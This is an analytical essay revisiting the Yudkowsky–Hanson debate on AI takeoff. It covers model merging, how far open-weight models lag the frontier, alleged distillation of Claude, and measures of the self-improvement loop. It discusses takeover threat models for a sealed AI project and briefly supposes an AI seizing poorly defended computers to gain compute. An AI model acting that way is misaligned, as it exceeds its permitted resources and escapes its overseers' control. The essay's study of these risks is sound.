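Averaging two networks' weights fails if the corresponding weights have different functions. Suppose that in one network the first unit responds to round things and the second to red things, while in the other these roles are reversed. Both networks can recognise an apple. After averaging, each unit responds partly to roundness and partly to redness, so the merged network can no longer distinguish these properties. Networks that start from different random weights usually have this problem throughout.

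Two networks that began as copies of the same partly trained model are much easier to merge, because most of their units still have the same roles. If one developer trained a copy on medical text and another trained a copy on legal text, averaging their weights might produce a network useful for both. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights can end up with similar solutions, apart from the order of their units. Rearranging the units before merging may therefore help in some cases, but not when the architectures differ.

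Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disagreed about how restrictive the limits on averaging models are. One had thought averaging worked only for diffusion models, which generate images. Another cited successful merges of other image models and of language models, but said the models needed the same starting weights and early training. The first replied that this requirement was a huge obstacle because it ruled out most pairs of large language models.

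So far, unrelated models can most easily share messages and examples, while transferring lasting abilities directly from one model's weights to another's works best between closely related models. This largely supports Yudkowsky's distinction between diverse AIs and a code-clade, though he was too pessimistic about how much diverse AIs could exchange.

### Did Hanson win this point?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls Hanson the "clear winner" on whether AIs can share what they have learned. As he predicted, AI developers largely settled on one architecture. They also routinely reuse trained networks for new tasks, adapt language models to handle images, and average the weights of related image generators. The review argues that this would have surprised someone who remembered Yudkowsky's apple example.

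The convergence on transformers doesn't settle whether one AI can use what another has learned. Yudkowsky had already allowed for a shared architecture, since the two AIs in his apple example had the same source code. Two transformers from different companies still have different weights. Convergence has made it much easier to share methods of building AI, but it has helped less with sharing what a finished system has learned.

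Some commenters thought the review should have sided with Yudkowsky on this point. They observed that companies mostly train new models from scratch and throw away the old ones. One wrote that, apart from training on outputs, two language models seemed to have no way to learn from each other or improve each other's internal representations. Cache-to-Cache has since provided a partial exception, though the benefit of connecting to a different model was small and ended when the connection did.

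One commenter suggested another reason developers rarely connect language models to each other. Most of these models were trained on very similar text and learned much the same things, so connecting them adds little. A language model and a vision model have learned more distinct things, and developers connect those routinely. If this is right, developers rarely connect language models partly because they have little reason to, and the rarity doesn't show that one model can't use what another has learned.

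Yudkowsky had a related reason to doubt Hanson's picture of many specialised AIs trading skills. He compared human abilities to the products of an economy inside the brain, where many specialised parts exchange information. He thought an AI that could do human-level research in biology would need most of that economy, and could then learn many other jobs as well. Expecting it to do only biology would be like expecting an economy to make toasters but not light bulbs. General-purpose language models fit this view fairly well, and a model that can do more itself needs less from others.

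The review's examples also show people reusing AI components, not AIs trading knowledge themselves. An engineer who attaches a vision model to a language model chooses the parts, trains the connector and tests the result. The review acknowledges that AIs weren't yet enough like agents to trade for themselves. Language models now exchange messages in the systems Liu surveys, but those messages are usually about the task at hand, and the systems' designers decide which models may communicate.

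Hanson's argument depends little on who transfers improvements between AI projects. If engineers can quickly move one project's improvements into the others, no project gets far ahead. Who does the transferring matters more in Yudkowsky's scenario, because the engineers would have to keep up with an AI that was improving itself.

A race to build better AI also differs from the apple example because the most valuable discoveries may be new training methods, designs and experimental results, which developers can write down as text or code. A competitor can use these even if it cannot read the leader's representations. The second premise is therefore stronger for knowledge about how to build AI than for the skills inside a particular AI. None of these experiments shows what fraction of one project's discoveries the others could use, which determines how much a sealed project loses.

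A one-way project can use published text and code like anyone else, learn from the outputs of public models, and start from open-weight models. If it chose an unusual design, it could still read other people's papers and train on their models' answers, but it would have to adapt their code and could no longer merge their weights with its own. The closest forms of sharing, such as merging weights, would remain available only within families of related models. A family may span many organisations that start from the same open-weight model, or it may belong entirely to one company.

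## How long a leader can keep its knowledge to itself

A one-way project can use whatever the rest of the world publishes, so whether it pulls ahead depends mostly on how long it can keep its own discoveries private. According to the third of the five premises, it cannot do so for long. In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky could only argue about this by analogy with ordinary firms and the National Security Agency. Since then, researchers have measured how long other developers take to match the best AI models.

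### How knowledge gets out

A discovery can leave an AI company in several ways, and some give away much more than others.

| Route | What a competitor gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | A method | Rebuild the system and train it |
| Departing staff | Methods, including knowledge of what failed | Rebuild the system and train it |
| Released weights | A finished capability | Run the file |
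| Public access to a model | Answers to learn from | Train its own model on them |
| Theft of weights | A finished capability | Run the file without getting caught |
| News that something works | A direction to try | Find the method |

Even the last of these can be valuable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one company's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same, and they start trying seriously. OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Several competitors had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less computing power for training. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek may have had more than a direction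 to follow, since OpenAI suspected it of also training on answers from OpenAI's models.

Partial descriptions of a system also help others reproduce it. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but gave limited information about how to train it. Within seven months, a small team of academics had come close to reproducing it.

Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge both into and out of the leading companies. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but the leading companies also hire from universities and competitors, and they pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The leaders also read the open literature, so the spread of knowledge helps them as well as their followers.

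A stolen or released weights file gives a competitor the model but not necessarily the knowledge of how to build the next one. If the leader is improving quickly, the copy soon goes out of date. That would matter less if the model could do AI research, because the competitor could then use the copy to help develop better models.

Computing power, unlike knowledge, can't leak to competitors. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A competitor that learned a leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Most of these companies' computing goes to experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. They presumably wouldn't have to if they could copy most of what they needed.

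### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The four-month estimate is the average time between each day and that earlier date.

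The result depends heavily on what counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Their margins of error overlap so much that the two models may be equally capable.

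The gap in points, which averaged 8, also suggests a lag of more than four months. OpenAI took seven months to gain 7.7 points, from GPT-5 (150.0) in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) in March 2026.

Open-weight models once took much longer to catch up, at least on the WeirdML benchmark. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But in October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points. That average is much shorter than the time it took to match GPT-4, perhaps because the two analyses used different tests and Epoch AI's criterion is generous. The increase from three months to four is also smaller than the two months that a stricter criterion adds.

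Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. This comparison includes Chinese models with private weights but leaves out American open-weight models such as Llama.

A general index can hide differences between subjects. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compares open and closed models on two kinds of hacking test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems that suit a data analyst to ones that need ten years' experience in computer security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

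In the other tests, a model had to break into a simulated network and move through it by itself. One network, modelled on a company's, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far through it as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks. AISI had earlier measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so followers seemed to be getting closer.

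Later figures don't continue that trend. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an estimated lag of six to seven months in hacking, based on Zhipu AI's next model, GLM-5.3. In September, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the lag in hacking hasn't necessarily grown since July, but there is no sign that it is disappearing.

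These estimates don't measure the distance between the leader and its nearest competitor, which is usually another company with a closed model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, with ECI scores of 155.3 and 155.9, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later. Either knowledge passes between these companies quickly, or each makes similar discoveries on its own. Both would keep the leader's advantage small, but only the first would support the premise about secrets.

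### Why test scores can mislead

Developers know which tests a model will be judged on, and they can tune it to do well on them. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, so the true lag may be longer than four months.

A follower may also have imitated only part of what the leader can do. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The smallest of the distilled models scored 83.9% on the mathematics test but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Judged by mathematics alone, it would seem much closer to R1 than it was.

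Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be a larger example. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that ten weeks later, Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks. But Amodei's estimate was about hacking. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on offensive hacking tasks, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2.

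Another difficulty is that these lags are measured backwards, as the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which nobody can observe yet. The two can differ greatly after a sudden advance. According to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in June 2026, matching a closed model that was only 3.4 months older. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

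Release dates can also hide part of a lead. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, and those four months are as long as the whole lag Epoch AI measured. Some systems never enter the comparison. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, announced in May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score.

Followers may hold back their best models too, which would make the measured lag too long. A company that offers its best model only as an online service doesn't count as an open-weight developer, however close it is to the leader. Alibaba, for instance, released the weights of many earlier Qwen models but not those of Qwen 3.6 Plus. AISI also thinks it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

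The secrecy of unreleased models matters more to the argument about isolated AI than to most customers, because comparing public test scores would not reveal a company like Hanson's UberTool unless it had to release something to pay for its computers.

### Accusations of large-scale distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

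MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Most of the questions concerned programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to grade other answers for use in DeepSeek's training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If the account is right, MiniMax began collecting the new model's answers within a day of its release, although it still had to train on them.

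Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other AI companies confirmed part of this, but the public can't check it. Anthropic already favoured restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it used the accusations to support them. It argued that Chinese companies owed much of their progress to American models and needed advanced chips to copy them on this scale.

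None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. According to the CNN report *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had made similar allegations against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee earlier that month, and DeepSeek hadn't commented on those either.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. DeepSeek's share looks much less important, at little more than 1 billion tokens if its exchanges were about as long as MiniMax's. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A company that relies on distillation will also struggle to overtake the model it learns from, and it still needs a lot of its own trial-and-error training to build a model that reasons well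 across many kinds of task.

The dispute grew in July. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reports White House adviser Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had built a special platform for distilling American models and had used Fable 5 to make K3. China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes sceptical researchers outside the two governments, some of whom saw no evidence for the claim, while others pointed to K3's technical innovations.

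Anthropic made more detailed allegations in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It claimed that Moonshot had secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and then trained on the exchanges. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* puts the number of fraudulent accounts at 5,380. Nearly 300,000 customer requests went through in one ten-day period. Moonshot's exchanges with Claude totalled more than 23 million between May and July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. That is nearly seven times the number Anthropic had reported for Moonshot in February.

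Moonshot declined to comment. DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused of similar practices, didn't respond to requests for comment. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation.

Between the two reports, Anthropic had been banning accounts, improving its detection and sharing information with other companies. Better detection may partly explain the higher count. But if Moonshot had 23 million exchanges over three months, after Anthropic had publicly accused it, then a company that sells access to its model will find it very hard to stop a determined competitor from learning from that model. Blocking the competitor directly may not be enough. Anthropic also alleged that another Chinese company, SenseTime, had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

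### Keeping models back

The surest defence against distillation is not to let outsiders use the model. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. AISI counted it among the largest advances in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023, and Epoch AI placed it about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of such abilities. AISI's estimate that followers lag by four to seven months is based on how long they took to match earlier models, and the institute warned that followers may not match this advance as quickly.

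A restricted release closes only one of the routes. Competitors couldn't train on Mythos Preview's answers without access, but they still learned that an AI could do what Anthropic said it could. A company could avoid revealing even that by keeping the model secret, but it would then forgo the model's revenue and might find it harder to raise money and hire people.

Anthropic is also trying to make its models' answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. If that works, it could keep selling access while giving away less of its knowledge. This is hard because a clear explanation helps a customer for much the same reason that it helps a model being trained on it.

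Companies have changed their policies on releasing weights in both directions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that open-source AI was the way forward, but in April 2026 Meta offered its Muse Spark model only as an online service, though it planned to release open versions of its new models eventually. The Chinese search company Baidu had kept its models closed, but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after the success of DeepSeek-R1. A company that is behind has less to lose by releasing its weights and may gain users, much as Katz and Shapiro found that firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility. If so, weights will mostly come from followers, and each release will do more to help other followers than to reveal the leader's secrets.

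### Lags in earlier technology races

Governments have tried much harder than AI companies to keep some technologies secret. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Soviet spies had obtained detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The theft gave the Soviet Union a proven method, but building the bomb still took four years, largely because the country had to find uranium and build the reactors and plants to make plutonium. An AI developer that steals a training method also needs enough chips to use it, though it needs far fewer if it steals the model's weights.

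Lags in the space race were shorter. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched one less than four months later. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and John Glenn did so ten months later. These intervals are close to the recent lags in AI, but they don't measure how long the United States took to learn how to build rockets and satellites. It had been developing them for years before the first Soviet launch and had nearly finished by then.

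The same may be true of AI companies whose models reach similar scores within weeks of each other. A short lag between two large, well-funded programmes doesn't show that a secret method would spread quickly to a developer that wasn't already working on it. The bomb is probably the better comparison for a discovery no one else expected.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, which was not long enough to take over the world with them, and it didn't try to. A lead of a few months over other AI developers could matter more than those four years did if the leader's AI speeds up its own development during that time, since atomic bombs couldn't help the United States design better ones.

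### Will lags shrink as progress speeds up?

When progress speeds up, a leader's advantage grows unless the lag shrinks to match. AI might well help followers catch up sooner. They can use it to read papers, write code and work out how a competitor's product works, and they don't need the best model for that. Epoch AI's October 2026 listing includes a report on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. From these fixes alone, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model months behind the best closed ones, identified the weaknesses they repaired and wrote working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

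Training a model is harder to speed up than working out the leader's method. Suppose a follower is four months behind because it needs one month to work out the method and three to train a model with it. If AI makes both the leader's progress and the follower's work on the method four times as fast, but training still takes three months, the lag falls only to three and a quarter months. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 13 months, so its advantage more than triples.

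This example may be unfair to the followers, because the leader has to train its models too. To become four times as fast while each training run still took three months, the leader would need enough computers for several runs at once, or would have to get many of its advances from better software around an existing model. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies will benefit most from AI that does research, because they can run more copies of the best models. In April 2026, it described these gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

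If AI mainly speeds up imitation, the lag in months should fall while the gap in points stays roughly level. If training and computing power hold the followers back, the lag should stay at several months while the gap in points grows. Between Epoch AI's estimates of October 2025 and May 2026, the lag rose from three months to four and the gap from 7 points to 8. These changes are too small to show which explanation is right.

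## Whether self-improvement can make up for a smaller pool

A project with a small share of the world's researchers might still get ahead if its AI improved itself fast enough. The fourth of the five premises is that no self-improvement loop is that strong. In "Wrapping Up", a post near the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson traced the disagreement to how much of an AI's ability comes from its architecture rather than its content.

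### Twenty insights

In a language model, the transformer design is architecture in Hanson's sense. The facts and skills the model has learned are content, although they are much less modular than he imagined because a neural network spreads them through its weights. Modular parts are easy to copy into another system, while a change to the architecture affects everything built on it. If AIs improve mainly by adding content, whoever can draw on the most content has the advantage, but if architecture matters more, a small team could gain a great deal from a few ideas of its own.

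Hanson therefore asked how powerful architectural insights are and how quickly a project can find them. He imagined a project finding twenty insights in a row, each doubling the system's effectiveness and so helping just enough to find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. He thought this was still "nowhere near enough" for a project to go from unnoticed to taking over the world.

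He didn't explain why, but a rough comparison makes it plausible. If the project starts with the abilities of one person, a millionfold improvement gives it the abilities of a million people, but the world has more than eight billion. Yudkowsky would object to counting minds this way.

A large AI company starts from a much stronger position. By the earlier calculation, if researchers never duplicate one another's work, a sealed project with 1% of the world's research effort has to be 99 times as productive as everyone else to keep up, which takes seven doublings. If λ is three-quarters, it has to be 31 times as productive, which takes five. Twenty doublings would be far more than it needed, as long as it kept them secret and nobody else found them.

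Hanson doubted that such insights would come close together. He had seen AI researchers endlessly rearrange a few architectural ideas in systems that had little content. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. He cited an estimate that the land in and around New York City was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of how people had organised the place. Yet nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one, and use the profits to find an even better theory. Cities work well because people have got a huge number of interdependent details right, and Hanson expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

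### When one improvement leads to another

Yudkowsky answered that a better mind finds further improvements faster. Suppose the first of the twenty doublings takes a year, and each one makes the AI twice as fast at research. If the insights are all equally hard to find, the second doubling takes six months, the third takes three, and all twenty take just under two years. If each insight is twice as hard to find as the one before, every doubling takes a year, and all twenty take twenty years. If each is three times as hard, the twentieth doubling alone takes more than 2,000 years. Progress speeds up only if the AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

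Yudkowsky didn't think that every self-improving program would take off. A compiler that makes code run faster can be run on its own code. It might become 50% faster, but it would still produce the same output, so running it on itself again would gain nothing. Lenat's program Eurisko improved some of its own rules, and the better rules produced a few more improvements, but then the improvements stopped.

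To describe the difference, Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction leads to. For an AI, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81 more, and so on. The total, including the first, is

1 / (1 − k)

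which is 10. With *k* at 0.99 the total is 100. Once *k* reaches 1 there is no limit. If it is 1.1, the first 50 rounds produce over 1,100 improvements and the next 50 produce more than 136,000.

A *k* below 1 can still be very valuable. If programmers keep supplying improvements and each leads to nine more, the project progresses ten times as fast as it would with its programmers alone. A sealed project with 10% of world effort could then keep up, as long as nobody else had a similar loop.

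*k* alone doesn't determine how quickly growth happens. In Yudkowsky's nuclear example, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,155 rounds when *k* is 1.0006, which he said can take a tenth of a second. If each round of AI improvement required a three-month training run, doubling at the same *k* would take nearly 290 years.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that most models of self-improvement neglect the length of each round, which it calls the generation time. If every round takes three months, ability can grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. The rounds would have to keep getting shorter for that to happen. If the first takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into six months. Real rounds must have some minimum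 length, and the paper predicts that any faster-than-exponential growth will end when developers can't shorten them further.

More computing power can raise *k* without any new idea, just as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already planned. If it took over poorly defended computers or rented many more, it might have ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this made it only ten times as fast, every later improvement would also run on the larger system. An increase this large is probably harder to get now, because the leading companies already spend heavily on computers.

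Yudkowsky expected a self-improvement loop either to fizzle out or to explode, because only an exactly right rate of diminishing returns would produce steady growth. Hanson replied that dozens of things in an economy speed one another up, yet the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can easily produce growth that accelerates to infinity. The formula for *k* supports Hanson. For any *k* below 1, if the outside supply of researchers and computers grows by a steady percentage, progress does too. An AI that depended entirely on itself, however, would probably either fizzle out or explode, as Yudkowsky expected.

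Yudkowsky also described a path in which researchers build a mind that does many things well but can't redesign itself, and smoothly improve it to average human ability. He considered this less likely and wrote that it would count against him to some degree. He ruled out a continuation in which they keep improving it smoothly past the cleverest humans without setting off an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes something close to the first path. Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote their own code. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. The path Yudkowsky ruled out hasn't yet had time to happen.

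### A few large steps or many small ones?

Hanson's doubts about the twenty insights rest on a broader view of research. Bergal (2019), an AI Impacts researcher who had interviewed him, uses his word "lumpiness" for how much progress comes from a few big improvements rather than a steady series of small ones. Hanson thinks most research, including AI research, is not very lumpy. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he also thought it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI, because people would know more later. Waiting is much riskier if one large step could come without warning.

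Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this again in 2017, when DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero. This program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and became stronger than earlier versions that had studied human games. Yudkowsky emphasised that it had improved very quickly without using anything people had learned about Go. He thought this looked much more like his own scenario than Hanson's, even though the program hadn't redesigned itself.

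Hanson replied that one big advance is weak evidence of how large advances usually are, just as one large earthquake is weak evidence about earthquakes in general. Two in a row would be better evidence. When Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending, Hanson proposed looking at citations. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, the field's citations should be concentrated on unusually few papers. But previous research had found that citations follow nearly the same pattern in most fields, after adjusting for how much each field cites.

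Citations aren't a very good test, as Hanson partly acknowledged. They may reflect a paper's rank within its field, and every field has a most important paper, whether or not it changed much. Another difficulty, raised by one of his readers, is that small steps in research can lead to a large step in what a technology can do. The first atomic bomb depended on many small advances, none of which produced an explosion by itself, but together they took the yield from nothing to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT.

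AlphaGo Zero could also generate all its own experience, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Most projects lack this advantage. An AI that needs to know about medicine or law has to get much of its knowledge from the world.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives a more direct measure of step size. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. This is about the same as five of Hanson's doublings, but each improvement averaged only a little over 4%. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% gain took around 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate the whole series took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person, though METR considers the estimate very uncertain. A sealed project would have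 to repeat many of those failures, because it couldn't learn what others had already tried.

The speedrun may miss ideas that help only in much larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested for such ideas by training three kinds of network at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the type of network widely used for language before transformers. They wanted to know whether the largest gains had come from innovations that help more at larger scale or from many small changes that help equally at any scale.

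*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from this work of how quickly better methods reduced the computing power needed to reach the same result in the first and largest stage of training. The reduction was 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest ones. Over ten years, efficiency would double about six times at the first rate and about thirteen times at the second. An insight can thus look minor in a small experiment and turn out to be very important in a large one. A project with few computers would have trouble finding such an insight and would gain little from it.

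Whether a gain stays local depends on secrecy as well as size. The transformer was a large insight, but Google researchers published it in 2017, so every other developer could use it too. If one company had made all 82 speedrun improvements in private, it could have trained the model 33 times as fast as everyone else without a single large insight. These improvements might also have been harder to copy than one large insight, because other developers would have had no single impressive result to guide their search.

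Luck matters more when progress comes in a few large steps than in many small ones, which gives a small project a better chance of winning. If a single discovery decides the race, a project with 10% of the world's research effort has about a one in ten chance of making that discovery. If the race depends on 82 equally important discoveries, the same project can expect to make about eight, and it has practically no chance of making most of them.

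Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks. It discusses a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, often from different firms. One service might design new systems while others tested them or collected feedback from users. The self-improvement loop would run through all of these services rather than a single AI, and the gains would be spread among the firms that supplied them.

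Drexler's critics replied that many tasks don't divide neatly. In image recognition and language processing, a single system trained on the whole task had done better than one that people assembled from separate parts. Hanson compared the critics' argument to the old belief that capitalism would end with a few giant firms. Companies keep work in-house when they need to coordinate it closely, but otherwise they often do better to buy from others, and most industries haven't ended up with one huge firm. He also pointed out that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure. The success of general-purpose language models has since supported the critics' claim about tasks. One model can now write code, plan an experiment and review the results, so one company can run much of the research loop by itself.

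### How strong the loop is now

The growth equation can represent an AI that does its own research. Let *K* stand for the efficiency of AI software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort equals the amount of hardware, *H*, multiplied by *K*. Putting this into the equation gives

dK/dt = c · H^λ · K^(λ+φ)

With a self-improvement loop and a fixed amount of hardware, growth speeds up if λ + φ is greater than 1. Without the loop, φ alone has to exceed 1. If λ is 0.75, the loop lowers the threshold for φ to 0.25. The estimated φ of 0.8 for computer chips is well above that threshold, but the estimate of −2 for the whole American economy is far below it.

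Neither of those figures is about AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort on it has grown. If the software has improved faster, λ + φ is greater than 1. Forethought concludes that it probably has, and that the first AIs able to do all AI research might therefore produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computers. The two main obstacles Forethought considers are that a fixed number of computers can run only so many experiments at once and that every new generation of AI takes time to train.

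Cunningham and colleagues study the period before AI does all the research. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the number of human researchers and computers stopped growing. This would require three effects to be strong enough: research effort improving the software, better software making the AI more capable, and more capable AI adding to research effort.

For the first link, they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. This is less favourable than Forethought's estimate. Even with full automation, it falls exactly on the borderline between progress fizzling out and accelerating.

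For the second link, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. For the loop to keep accelerating, those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

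They have very little evidence about the third link. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made programmers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of 15%. Even 9% is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because faster programming speeds up only part of research.

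With these figures, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the level at which it would sustain its own acceleration. A loop well below that level can still make a big difference. The strength works like *k*, so if it stayed at 0.56, the loop would eventually multiply the growth that comes from adding people and computers by 1/(1−0.56), or about 2.3. If AI had only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the strength would be 0.28 and the multiplier about 1.4.

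The result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has been improving, and estimates vary widely. The table repeats the calculation for several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort assumed to triple each year in every case.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Research gain needed per index point | Loop strength if the actual gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|
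| 1.5-fold | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 |

The first two rows use the growth rates from Gundlach and colleagues, which cover only the first stage of training. The last row uses a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI for the whole process, and there the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than the table assumes, which would make the loop weaker because each improvement would have taken more effort. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

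Cunningham and colleagues think the self-improvement loop is probably getting stronger, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

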